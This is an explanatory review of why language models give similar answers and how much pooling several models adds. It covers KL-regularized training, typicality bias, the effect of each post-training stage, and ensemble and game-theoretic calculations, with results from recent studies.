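p(a)/p(b) = q(a)/q(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to show why the optimum often has a single peak. If one answer has a slightly higher reward and the penalty is weak, the exponential term becomes enormous. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that was equally likely under the reference model. If the rewards are equal, the exponential term is 1 and the ratio does not change, so an answer that the reference model rarely gave remains rare even though it is just as good. A model that solves the training problem correctly can therefore lose variety or fail to gain it.

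By this formula, equally good answers should at least keep their original proportions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer a reason why they might not. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare responses share this tendency, which the paper calls typicality bias, then a familiar answer will earn a higher reward than an unfamiliar one of the same quality. The paper uses a base model's probability as a measure of familiarity and writes the reward as:

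r(y) = u(y) + α ln q(y)

Here u(y) is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives:

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

For answers of equal quality, the last term is the same and drops out. Training then raises each probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Any bias above zero makes the exponent greater than 1, which favours answers that were already more likely. Suppose three equally good answers start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.16.

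| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Effective number | Chance that two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 38% |
| After training | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 64% |

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole answers and becomes part of the model. Raising the temperature of individual tokens would not exactly undo it.

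To test for typicality bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for both correctness and overall helpfulness. Raters tended to find the response that was more probable under a base model more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

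This is evidence that a bias exists, but it doesn't establish how much variety the bias removes. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable, so α could partly reflect real quality. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the whole answer. The exponent would then be 1.03 if β were 0.1 but 3.9 if β were 0.001. The same bias could be negligible or severe depending on β, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose. Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a reward model can reproduce people's preferences perfectly and still contain it.

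Real training can also narrow answers more than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum would keep the two in their original proportions. Instead, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving a single number, usually 1, which was more likely from the start. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. A model that always outputs 1 gets the same average reward as one that alternates, so only the penalty corrects an imbalance that arises by chance, and it may be too weak.

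Such collapse does not always happen in practice. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user requests with a reward model, the average number of distinct answers on a creative test fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another. Both drops are within the margin of error. They also propose a modified reward that keeps all good answers likely, one of several training methods meant to preserve diversity.

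### The dispute over which stage matters most

Several studies attribute most of the sameness to preference training or to post-training as a whole. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked models each question ten times. All ten answers had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the finished assistant. Parikh cites Liu as tracing the narrowing to preference training. Karouzos and colleagues report that earlier work by Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in diversity at DPO in story writing, that O'Mahony and colleagues blamed the reward step in creative tasks, and that Dang and colleagues blamed supervised fine-tuning in reasoning tasks.

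Liu's comparison of a base model with a finished one can't separate the effects of the different training stages. The size of the effect also varied greatly between models. The rate was only 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a good model should often give the same answer ten times. Liu's comparison is weaker evidence about open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor.

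Fortier and colleagues tested open questions by giving 100 Infinity-Chat prompts to two sizes each of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 and measuring the embedding similarity of the answers after each stage of post-training. Average similarity was already above 0.7 for most prompts after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages raised it only a little. The prompts that produced the most similar answers also stayed largely the same, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 from one stage to the next. The experiment shows that preference training added little similarity. It doesn't show how much supervised fine-tuning added, because it had no base model for comparison and because Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically score about 0.7 too.

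Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest why the studies disagree. In the Think version, the narrow examples removed most of the variety at the first stage and left little for preference training to remove. The Instruct version entered preference training with more variety and lost more of it, both in absolute terms and as a share of what remained (about 37%, compared with 11% for Think). The two versions ended up nearly equally repetitive, but researchers studying only one version would have attributed this to a different mix of stages than researchers studying the other.

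On present evidence, supervised fine-tuning usually removes the most variety from the outputs of models with public checkpoints, and preference training removes a further amount that depends on the earlier training. By then, the base model has usually already determined which answer will remain.

### Why different companies' models share a favourite

When post-training narrows models' outputs, models that already favour the same answer agree more often, and models that favour different answers agree less often. In the example above, two models that both start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 agree 38% of the time before training and 64% afterwards. If the second model instead prefers answer B, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, they agree 34% of the time before training and 27% afterwards. The limit on ensembles therefore depends on why models favour the same answer.

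Models probably converge on the same answers partly because developers train their base models on much of the same web text. Fortier and colleagues' experiment with the offer of help gives some support for this, because it used three base models from different organisations. The table shows the most common image for each topic.

| Base model | Time | Nostalgia | Doubt | Language | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
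| Llama 3.1 8B | river, 87% | time machine, 30% | shadow, 51% | bridge, 21% | light, 33% |
| OLMo 3 7B | thief, 85% | blanket, 31% | shadow, 30% | bridge, 56% | candle, 29% |
| Qwen3 8B | thief, 76% | ghost, 16% | shadow, 37% | bridge, 43% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models give the same top answer for doubt and for language, and their top answers for hope are all sources of light. Their top answers for nostalgia have nothing in common, and Llama's for time differs sharply from the other two. Together with the census's ranking test, this shows that some cross-model similarity exists before post-training. Shared web text may be the cause, but this is an inference, since neither study examined the base models' training data.

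Parikh's data count against the simplest version of the web-text explanation, which is that models give whichever word is most common. For each category, Parikh listed every answer that any model gave and looked up how often each word occurs in a large collection of texts. The modal answer was the most frequent word on the list in only 14 of 96 categories. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models chose among these answers in proportion to word frequency, the modal answer's share would average 12%, but it was actually 63%.

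Within a category, more frequent words tended to be more common answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the frequency of the winning word had almost no relation to how dominant it was. The test also did not measure how frequent a word is in a particular context. "Oak" may be the usual example in sentences about trees even if another tree's name is more common overall, and nobody has yet checked this for the census categories. Fortier and colleagues likewise report, from a preliminary analysis, that frequency in the pretraining text can't by itself predict which metaphors models use most.

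Similar post-training could also lead different models to favour the same answers. Developers want their models to play much the same helpful-assistant role, and briefly imitating that role was enough to narrow the range of metaphors the base models produced. If raters at different companies all favour familiar text, preference training would also push every model towards familiar answers. Both explanations are plausible, but no one has tested whether either effect makes models from different companies more alike.

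Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, as the sources of OLMo's training examples show. This is called distillation when a student model learns from a teacher. The student should pick up some of the answers its teacher gives most often, and two students of one teacher should come to resemble each other. Chatbot text on the web could have a similar effect on base models. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's base model needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text. If so, agreement between recent base models may partly come from earlier chatbots.

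It is unclear how much distillation contributes. DeepSeek v3-0324 was trained on outputs from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and it gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 census categories, so distillation may have reduced its variety. But it can't simply have copied R1's level of conventionality, because its surprisal was lower than R1's (1.61 bits compared with 1.92). DeepSeek v3.2's training lineage also includes model-written reasoning, yet it gave the same answer all eight times in only 7 categories and was among the least conventional models in the census.

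Parikh found a more specific trace of model-written data in OLMo. The word "serendipity" appears in 395 of the 2.15 million examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Some of these examples show a model using software tools, and in them a simulated random-word tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. OLMo 3.1 32B began to output the word at this stage of training. The timing suggests that the fine-tuning data may be the cause, but this is only a correlation, and the smaller OLMo model never produced "serendipity" in 50 attempts at any stage.

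Parikh proposes testing this by fine-tuning a base model with and without those examples. The result may not apply to the rest of the census. The OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" when asked for a word, but it already ranked most of the other modal answers first, so removing a few hundred examples would probably change those answers much less.

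## Why adding models adds few distinct answers

The effect on an ensemble depends only on how likely each model is to give each answer, regardless of why models tend to give the same ones. These probabilities determine how many distinct answers a pool will contain, whether several models will do better than one, and how much each extra model adds.

### The expected number of distinct answers

Suppose a user asks model i the same question nᵢ times, each time in a new conversation. Let pᵢ(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, in any wording. A single reply misses that answer with probability 1 − pᵢ(a). The replies are independent, so the probability that all nᵢ of them miss it is 1 − pᵢ(a) to the power nᵢ. Multiplying these numbers across the models gives the probability that the whole pool lacks the answer. One minus that product is the probability that the pool contains it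 at least once. Adding this up over all valid answers gives:

expected distinct answers = Σₐ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ(a))^nᵢ]

Here Σₐ adds over the valid answers and Πᵢ multiplies over the models. The formula applies only if the models answer separately, so it does not cover debate.

With one valid reply from each of two models, the formula reduces to 2 − Σₐ p₁(a)p₂(a). The sum is the agreement rate, the probability that the two replies match.

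*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement rates for 16 models and 301 people. The models and people had to name an example from each of twelve categories, such as cities, colours and diseases, and each model answered every question 50 times. The table shows the agreement rates when they only had to give a valid answer.

| Two answers from | Agreement rate | Expected distinct answers |
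|---|---|---|
| The same model | 58% | 1.42 |
| Two different models | 37% | 1.63 |
| Two people | 14% | 1.86 |

A second reply differs from the first 42% of the time if it comes from the same model and 63% of the time if it comes from another. For pairs of short answers, switching models clearly helps, though asking a second person would help much more.

### Several models against one at the same budget

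If all the models have the same distribution, an ensemble has no advantage. The terms for different models are then powers of the same number, so only the total number of replies, N, matters:

expected distinct answers = Σₐ [1 − (1 − p(a))^N]

Ten models asked once each will give as many distinct answers, on average, as one of them asked ten times. The formula for this average is Hurlbert's diversity, which ecologists use to calculate how many species they expect to find in a sample of a given size, as *The generalized Simpson's entropy is a measure of biodiversity* explains.

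If the distributions differ, splitting the budget equally gives at least as many distinct answers as the average member would give with the whole budget. To see why, take M models and a total of N replies, with N/M from each. For a given answer, let qᵢ be the probability that model i would miss it if that model supplied all N replies. The ensemble misses it with probability:

(q₁ × q₂ × … × q_M)^(1/M)

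The ensemble's probability of missing a particular answer is the geometric mean of its members' probabilities of missing it. A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so the ensemble is no more likely to miss the answer than its members are on average. Its expected number of distinct answers is therefore at least as high as the members' average.

This result also affects how to interpret the agreement rates above. Averaged over all pairs, different models can't agree with each other more often than models agree with themselves, so the 37% could not have been higher than the 58%. The size of the gap is informative, though, because the gap could have been close to zero.

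An ensemble can still do worse than its best member. Suppose model A names each of ten trees equally often, and model B always names the oak, which is one of those ten.

| Ten replies from | Expected distinct trees |
|---|---|
| A only | 6.5 |
| B only | 1.0 |
| A and B, five each | 4.7 |

The even split beats the members' average of 3.8 but falls well short of A alone, because four of B's five replies are certain to be repeats. Taking nine replies from A and one from B would give 6.5 again, because the first reply in a pool is always new, whichever model supplies it.

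In Ballestero and colleagues' tests, the smallest DeepSeek model agreed with itself only 27% of the time, so two of its answers contain 1.73 distinct ones on average, compared with 1.63 for two answers from different models. This calculation assumes that nearly all its answers were valid, because an invalid answer can also lower the agreement rate.

Users often can't tell in advance which model will be best. Liu and colleagues found that different models did best on different open-ended questions. Picking the best model for each question would have given a diversity coverage of 33.0%, compared with 23.8% for the model that was best overall. Splitting a fixed number of replies among several models protects a user who can't make that choice from relying on a very repetitive model, but some of the replies then come from models that add little.

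### Ten models with one answer each

In the one-word census, the modal answer had an average share of 0.69 across the 20 categories that Parikh compared with human data. If each of ten models gives the modal answer with that probability, the number of distinct answers depends on what the models output the rest of the time.

In the best case, the modal answer is the only one that any two models share. The ten models' pool almost certainly contains that answer and, on average, 10 × 0.31 = 3.1 others, for a total of about 4.1 distinct answers.

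The census suggests that this is too optimistic, because models that avoid the modal answer often share a runner-up. If 90% of the other answers fall on one runner-up, each model gives it with probability 0.279 and gives an answer all its own with probability 0.031. The expected count is:

(1 − 0.31¹⁰) + (1 − 0.721¹⁰) + 10 × 0.031 ≈ 1.00 + 0.96 + 0.31 ≈ 2.3

For comparison, if ten models each chose evenly among 100 valid answers, they would give 100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 9.6, distinct answers. The next table shows all three cases for other ensemble sizes.

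| Models, one answer each | Modal answer at 0.69, all others unique | Modal answer at 0.69, shared runner-up | Even choice among 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 10.3 | 2.9 | 26.0 |
| 100 | 32.0 | 5.1 | 63.4 |

With a shared runner-up, the first few models produce both common answers and later ones add almost nothing. Going from ten models to eleven adds 0.04 of a distinct answer, and doubling the count from 2.3 to 4.6 would take about 82 models. In Parikh's words, a person who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution", which in these examples would give between 1.7 and 1.9 distinct answers. The last column shows that some repetition is unavoidable even when every answer is equally likely, since 100 models choosing among 100 such answers would still miss about 37 of them.

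The figure of 4.1 doesn't depend on the models being identical. If the modal answer takes an average share m of the models' answers, then N models give N × (1 − m) other answers on average, so the pool can't be expected to contain more than:

1 + N × (1 − m)

This limit is the same whether every model gives the most common answer 69% of the time or 69% of the models always give it. The two cases differ greatly, however, for one model asked repeatedly. In the second case, ten replies from a model that always gives the same answer would contain one distinct answer, while ten from the ensemble would contain about four.

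The figure of 2.3 is less certain, because not every runner-up is as dominant as mustard, at 91%. Mango took only 77% of the fruits other than apples. Both examples also come from categories with a strong favorite. Across all 96 categories, the median share of the most common answer was 58%, which raises the limit for ten models from 4.1 distinct answers to 5.2. For people, whose most common answer took 36% in the 20 shared categories, the limit is 7.4.

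### Hard and practical limits

As the number of replies grows, the expected number of distinct valid answers approaches the number that at least one member has a nonzero chance of giving. Further sampling cannot exceed this limit, which only a new member, a different prompt or different settings can raise.

Decoding settings can make the hard limit on distinct answers very low. With greedy decoding, each model returns a single answer, so ten models can give at most ten distinct answers. Top-p sampling can also remove answers. Without such restrictions, a model gives every token some probability, so almost any answer is possible and the hard limit rarely matters.

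A user who collects a fixed number of replies may see far fewer distinct answers than the models give in total. If the user draws fruits at random from the answers in Parikh's census, ten replies will include "orange" only about 4% of the time, and it takes 191 replies to have a 50% chance of seeing it. Among ten students from the human norms, at least one would name it 78% of the time.

Users can estimate how many new answers more sampling would add from the answers they already have. Ecologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Alexander Steven Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. The most useful evidence is the number of answers that have appeared exactly once. Dividing that number by the total number of replies gives a rough probability that the next reply will be new. In the earlier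 set of seven "oak", two "maple" and one "baobab", only "baobab" appeared once, so the probability is about one in ten.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a more elaborate version of this method to estimate how many theorems a model can produce. The estimate combines the numbers of items that appeared once, twice, three times and so on, up to a cut-off. The study used about 100,000 queries to predict what 100 times as many would produce. The method assumes that later replies come from the same source as earlier ones, so for an ensemble it can predict what more replies from the same mix of models would add, but not what a new model would add.

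*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) gives evidence of a practical limit on longer answers. It measured how much of the range of human responses models cover when they list alternative uses for objects, list unrelated nouns, and write fan fiction. Each additional model added fewer new human responses to the pool's coverage. Even the combined pool covered less of the human range than a fixed-size sample of human responses. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage but produced more responses outside the human range. The measure doesn't count good ideas that no person in the sample had, so it may understate the models' variety, but it does show that they miss many ideas people have.

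The number of models is therefore a poor guide to the number of distinct answers. Vega-Barbas and colleagues suggest that five models with clearly different views may be more useful than twenty whose views converge.

A method that selects answers from a pool can only return answers the pool contains. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests four such methods on 100 ambiguous database questions, each with two or three correct interpretations. The share of those interpretations that a pool contains, called its coverage, is the most any selection method can recover. The four methods recovered only 51% to 53% of what their pools covered.

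### Correlated errors and effective votes

A formula that often appears in research on ensembles gives a much stricter ceiling, but it concerns votes. Suppose each of n models answers a question correctly with probability p, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share of models that are right. Each model contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of r × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n² gives:

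variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The same number of independent models would have a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ n. The correlated group is therefore as reliable an average as this many independent models:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) applied the formula to seven models that answered 555 multiple-choice questions. The models' errors had an average correlation (r) of 0.285, so the seven models were worth 7 ÷ 2.71, or 2.58, independent votes. As n grows, the formula approaches 1 ÷ r, so at this correlation no number of models would be worth more than about 3.5 votes.

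Panels of models that judge text have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Because of a correlation of 0.391 between judges, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, and the first five judges supplied about 90% of that. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges. On two related tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

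More sophisticated voting can't entirely remove the problem. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in one statistical model where all pairs are equally correlated, even the best way of combining the answers leaves some errors, however many models are added. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that 1 ÷ r is a limit only under equal correlation and need not apply to an ensemble with a more complicated pattern of errors.

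The formula measures how precise an average is and does not count creative answers. The effective number used earlier for diversity measures how answers spread over different groups. The formula also applies only to answers that are right or wrong. "Oak", "maple" and "baobab" are all correct replies to a request to name a tree, so there are no errors to correlate.

The formula would still fail if "oak" were treated as an error. Suppose ten identical models each give "oak" with probability 0.69, independently of one another. Their choices on that prompt are uncorrelated, so the formula gives ten effective votes, but their pool would contain between 2.3 and 4.1 distinct answers in the two cases worked out above.

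The formula can also make a pool look worse than it is. Nee and colleagues' seven models had only 2.58 effective votes, yet on 99.8% of the questions at least one model was right. A single correct model loses the vote to a majority of wrong ones, but its answer is still in the pool.

### When only unique answers score

Repetition costs more in a uniqueness task. If each model submits its answer as a separate entry, a model scores only when it gives a valid answer and every other model gives something else. The expected number of unique answers from one reply each is:

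Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) × Πⱼ≠ᵢ (1 − pⱼ(a))

When ten models share the same runner-up answer, on average only about 0.46 of their ten answers are unique, meaning that no other model gives them. The runner-up contributes 0.15 and the rare answers 0.31. The modal answer contributes practically nothing because it is almost never unique. Ten models choosing evenly among 100 answers would average 9.1 unique answers.

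Adding models can therefore lower the total score. In the runner-up case, a single model scores 1, two models together score 0.89, and five score 0.56. The total levels off at about ten models, then rises slowly, and it takes about 33 models to beat the single model.

These calculations assume that models don't react to competition. To test this, Ballestero and colleagues told each model that another language model was answering the same question and that it would be rewarded only if the two answers differed. A group of people got similar instructions and could earn a real bonus. The agreement rate fell from 58% to 27% for two copies of the same model, from 37% to 9% for different models, and from 14% to 4% for people.

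Two different models rewarded for differing thus give about 1.91 distinct answers, close to the 1.96 that two people give. The reward's effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with itself fell from 89% to 26%, while Gemma 3 27B's went from 92% to 93%. Pairs of models that agreed more often without the reward also tended to agree more often with it.

Two copies of a model have particular difficulty giving different answers, because the same reasoning leads both to the same "unusual" answer. If they answered deterministically and got the same instructions, they would always match. If one copy chose evenly at random among K answers, the probability of a match would be at most 1 in K whatever the other copy did, but the model would have to be able to choose that evenly.

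The best answer also depends on how many competitors use AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) compares each piece of work with that of one randomly chosen competitor and gives its author a fixed penalty if both have the same idea. Suppose two AI-assisted answers match 58% of the time and two human answers 14%, which are Ballestero and colleagues' agreement rates, and an AI-assisted answer matches a human one 10% of the time, a figure used only for illustration. The first person to use AI would then match competitors 10% of the time, compared with about 14% for everyone else. That advantage is gone once about 8% of competitors use the same model, and if everyone uses it, the rate is 58%.

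### Raghavan's model of competition

Raghavan uses game theory to study players who know that others are using the same kind of tool. Each of n players asks a model for one answer. Answer k is worth dₖ to a player who is the only one to give it. If C players give it, each receives:

dₖ ÷ C^γ

The number γ sets the strength of competition. When γ is 0, other players make no difference to a player's score, and when it is 1, players who give the same answer share its value equally. As γ grows without limit, the game becomes Scattergories, where only unique answers score.

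Players choose their probabilities but must keep their model's ranking of the answers. Raghavan looks for a symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone uses the same probabilities and nobody could gain by changing their own. Raghavan compares this equilibrium with the social optimum, the shared probabilities that produce the most total value.

The paper's simplest example has two players, answers worth 3 and 2, and equal sharing. A player without competition would always give the first answer. If both do so, each gets only 1.5. Let p be the probability that a player gives the first answer. In equilibrium both answers must be equally rewarding, given what the other player does:

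3 × (1 − p/2) = 2 × (1 − (1 − p)/2)

The solution is p = 0.8. At the social optimum p is 0.6. Total value counts each answer once if anyone gives it, and comes to the following:

| Both players' strategy | Chance of giving the first answer | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for competition | 100% | 3.0 |
| Equilibrium | 80% | 3.6 |
| Social optimum | 60% | 3.8 |

Competition makes the players vary their answers, but not enough, because a player who switches gets only part of the benefit. If both players are giving the first answer and one switches to the second, that player's payoff rises from 1.5 to 2, while the total value rises from 3 to 5. Most of the gain goes to the other player, who no longer shares the first answer.

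Raghavan proves that these patterns hold generally. Equilibrium answers become more varied as the number of players or the penalty for matching grows, but they are never more varied than the optimum. The optimum is worth at most twice the equilibrium. When only unique answers score, the equilibrium and the optimum are the same. In the example, the equilibrium is then also at 60%, although each player scores only 1.2 on average because neither gets the point when their answers match.

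If every valid answer is worth 1 and players who match share that value or lose more, the total value equals the expected number of distinct answers from identical models:

Σₖ [1 − (1 − pₖ)ⁿ]

Someone who pools answers from an ensemble therefore wants the social optimum, which requires more variety than competing users would choose. In the example, the players share a ranking, so none of them can give the second answer more than half the time. A second model that ranked the answers in the opposite order would let the players cover both answers every time, for a total of 5.

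### Six small models playing Scattergories

To test these predictions, Raghavan had six small open models, now several generations old, play 25 rounds of Scattergories, each with its own letter and category. Raghavan drew 2,000 answers per round from each model at each temperature and used them to simulate games with up to 15 players. Players could choose the temperature but not the prompt. A seventh model, Qwen2.5 7B, judged whether answers were valid. In the main tests, players who gave the same answer split the point equally, because the equilibrium and the optimum would coincide under the usual rule.

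The results largely matched the theory. The best temperature rose with the number of players, because variety became valuable enough to justify more invalid answers. Where an equilibrium existed, its temperature was no higher than the socially optimal one, and the loss in total value was small.

The ranking of the models also depended on competition. Llama 3.1 8B was the best of the six when playing alone, giving a valid answer 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Phi-3.5 Mini. With enough players or a stronger penalty for matching, Phi-3.5 did better than Llama. When players could choose between the two, a single player chose Llama, but in larger groups a clear majority chose Phi.

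The reason is that the models' variety came from different sources. Llama's first answer was usually valid, but raising its temperature mostly added a wide range of wrong answers. Phi made more mistakes but could produce more distinct valid answers. An exaggerated example shows how much this matters when only unique answers score. Suppose one model can produce only one valid answer but can do so every time, while another gives a valid answer 70% of the time, spread evenly over ten.

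| Players, all using the same model | Points per player, one valid answer | Points per player, ten valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

The 0.08 figure applies when the first model's players follow their best strategy, which is to give the valid answer one time in five and a wrong one otherwise. If they always gave the valid answer, they would all score zero.

A test that marks one answer at a time would rank the first model higher, so someone who used it to choose members for an ensemble would pick the wrong model. Raghavan suggests that more extensive post-training may have improved Llama's first answer and made the rest worse, but did not compare the models with their base versions. The scoring also counted "swordfish" and "sword fish" as different answers, which somewhat exaggerated the variety.

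A weaker model can still be useful when other players use different models. Llama 3.2 1B did worse than Llama 3.1 8B at every level of competition when all players used the same model, yet some players chose it in larger mixed groups. The same was true of every pair of the six models. In theory, only a model that ranks all answers exactly by their value can remain every player's choice against any rival.

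The experiment also supported the assumption that prompts matter less than the choice of model. Raghavan compared how each model ranked answers under 33 combinations of prompt and temperature, including prompts that asked for answers nobody else would think of. A clustering algorithm given only the distances between rankings sorted all the combinations correctly by model. The prompts were short, so detailed instructions or long lists of examples might have changed the rankings more.

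Another experiment used app icons instead of words. Players chose among four image models, and the player whose icon came closest to a hidden target won. Not every player chose the model with the best average result, and the icons became more varied as the number of players grew. The prediction that competition spreads users across models therefore doesn't depend on exact matches between answers.

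Offering more models does not always increase variety. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies a market in which companies each choose one model to offer their users. In one example, two equally large groups of users have different tastes. Two companies offer different models, and the groups get results worth 0.90 and 0.80, an average of 0.85. When a third model that is good for both groups becomes available, both companies switch to it, and the average falls to 0.84. The example is artificial and the loss is small, but it shows how a new model can reduce the number of models that people use.

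## What pooled models have achieved in experiments

In theory, when models answer separately, their pooled answers are on average at least as varied as the same number of answers from a typical member of the pool. Only experiments can show how large the advantage is and whether the pool beats its best member. Four recent studies give evidence on tasks without one right answer: interpreting psychotherapy cases, answering everyday requests, inventing products and proposing scientific research.

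The results of experiments with pooled models range from almost no benefit to ideas nearly as varied as people's. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers collected the answers, especially whether a model could see earlier answers before it gave the next one.

### Sixteen models reading the same case

Pooling helped least on the psychotherapy cases, where sixteen models had an average Vendi Score of 1.69, compared with 1.43 for a single model run repeatedly. Vega-Barbas and colleagues calculated the single-model score from random samples of sixteen readings of a case by one model, drawing thirty samples for nearly every combination of model and case.

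Both sets contain sixteen texts, so the ensemble had no advantage in numbers. Every prompt listed ten schools of therapy, in an order that changed between runs. The sixteen models in a run all saw the same order, while a single model's sixteen texts came from runs with different orders, which may have made them more varied. The researchers therefore treat the gap of 0.26 as a lower bound on the ensemble's benefit.

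The gap also looks smaller on the Vendi scale than in the underlying similarities. If all sixteen texts are equally similar, a score of 1.43 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.94, and 1.69 to about 0.91. The distance between two texts then rises from 0.058 to 0.091, a little under 60%. The same calculation gave 73% for Jiang and colleagues' large models and 74% for Qiu and colleagues' data. Switching models therefore increased the distance by a fairly normal proportion, but the absolute increase was small because the texts were so alike to begin with.

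Some features of the experiment probably lowered both scores. The models ran at a low temperature (0.4), and the prompt required each one to write in Spanish as an experienced clinical supervisor, in 600 to 800 words, with sections in a fixed order, starting with the name of a school of therapy from the menu. Sixteen people who followed those instructions would probably also write texts with similar embeddings.

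A low temperature doesn't necessarily put the ensemble at a disadvantage, though. It reduces the variation within each model, which contributes to both scores, but it may leave the differences between models intact. The researchers also turned reasoning off to keep the length limit effective, and the effect of that is uncertain too. It may have raised the scores, since models in Parikh's census gave less conventional answers without reasoning.

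Vega-Barbas and colleagues checked whether the menu explained the sameness. About 69% of the models in a typical run named the same school of therapy. The score was 1.70 in the quarter of runs with the least agreement on a school and 1.64 in the quarter with the most, so agreeing on a school made little difference. The check can't show what the models would have written without the template, because all of them followed it in every run.

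It is also unclear how well the score captures differences of interpretation. The therapist who wrote the fifteen cases designed seven to allow several readings. Those seven averaged 1.68, slightly below the average of 1.70 for the other eight. Either the score misses some differences between readings or the seven cases were less open to interpretation than intended. Nobody had independently checked how open they were. Scores varied more by type of problem, from 1.63 for trauma to 1.77 for depression.

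The models differed in consistent ways. Ministral 14B gave the reading furthest from the rest in 35% of runs, while four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. Size did not predict which model in a pair would be more distant, since it was the smaller model in the Claude and Mistral pairs and the larger in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs. Whether a model is the outlier also depends on the rest of the group. GPT-4o was the outlier in 67% of runs in an earlier ensemble of three models, but in only 20% of runs among the sixteen. Someone who wants to add an unusual model to an ensemble therefore has to compare it with the current members.

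### Product ideas from four companies' models

Mixing models produced a much more varied set of product ideas in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026). The study used a business school assignment to think of a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The benchmark was 200 of the ideas that 50 students wrote in 2021, before chatbots were widespread. Several models each generated 2,000 ideas, from which the researchers drew 100 at random. They measured diversity as the average embedding distance between two ideas in a set.

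| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.756 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 0.752 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.752 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.682 |

The mixed set of ideas was more diverse than the set from any single model, and the difference in diversity between it and the students' ideas was not statistically significant. This is evidence against a tight limit on the diversity of pooled models. If the models had been returning the same few products, a hundred of their ideas could not have been nearly as varied as the students'.

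The advantage over a single well-chosen model is much less certain. The mix beat GPT-4 Turbo by only 0.007, and the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap. The mix scored 0.027 above the four members' average of 0.736, but GPT-4 Turbo alone achieved about three-quarters of that improvement.

These figures also show how different the models' ideas were. When four models contribute 25 ideas each, 24% of all pairs come from the same model and 76% from two different ones. If the same-model pairs have an average distance of 0.736, the average for the other pairs has to be about 0.772:

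0.24 × 0.736 + 0.76 × 0.772 ≈ 0.763

Two ideas from different models were therefore about as far apart as two ideas from students, but only 5% further apart than two ideas from the same model. Mixing models added little variety here because each model's own ideas were already varied. In the psychotherapy study, outputs from different models were a little under 60% further apart than outputs from the same model.

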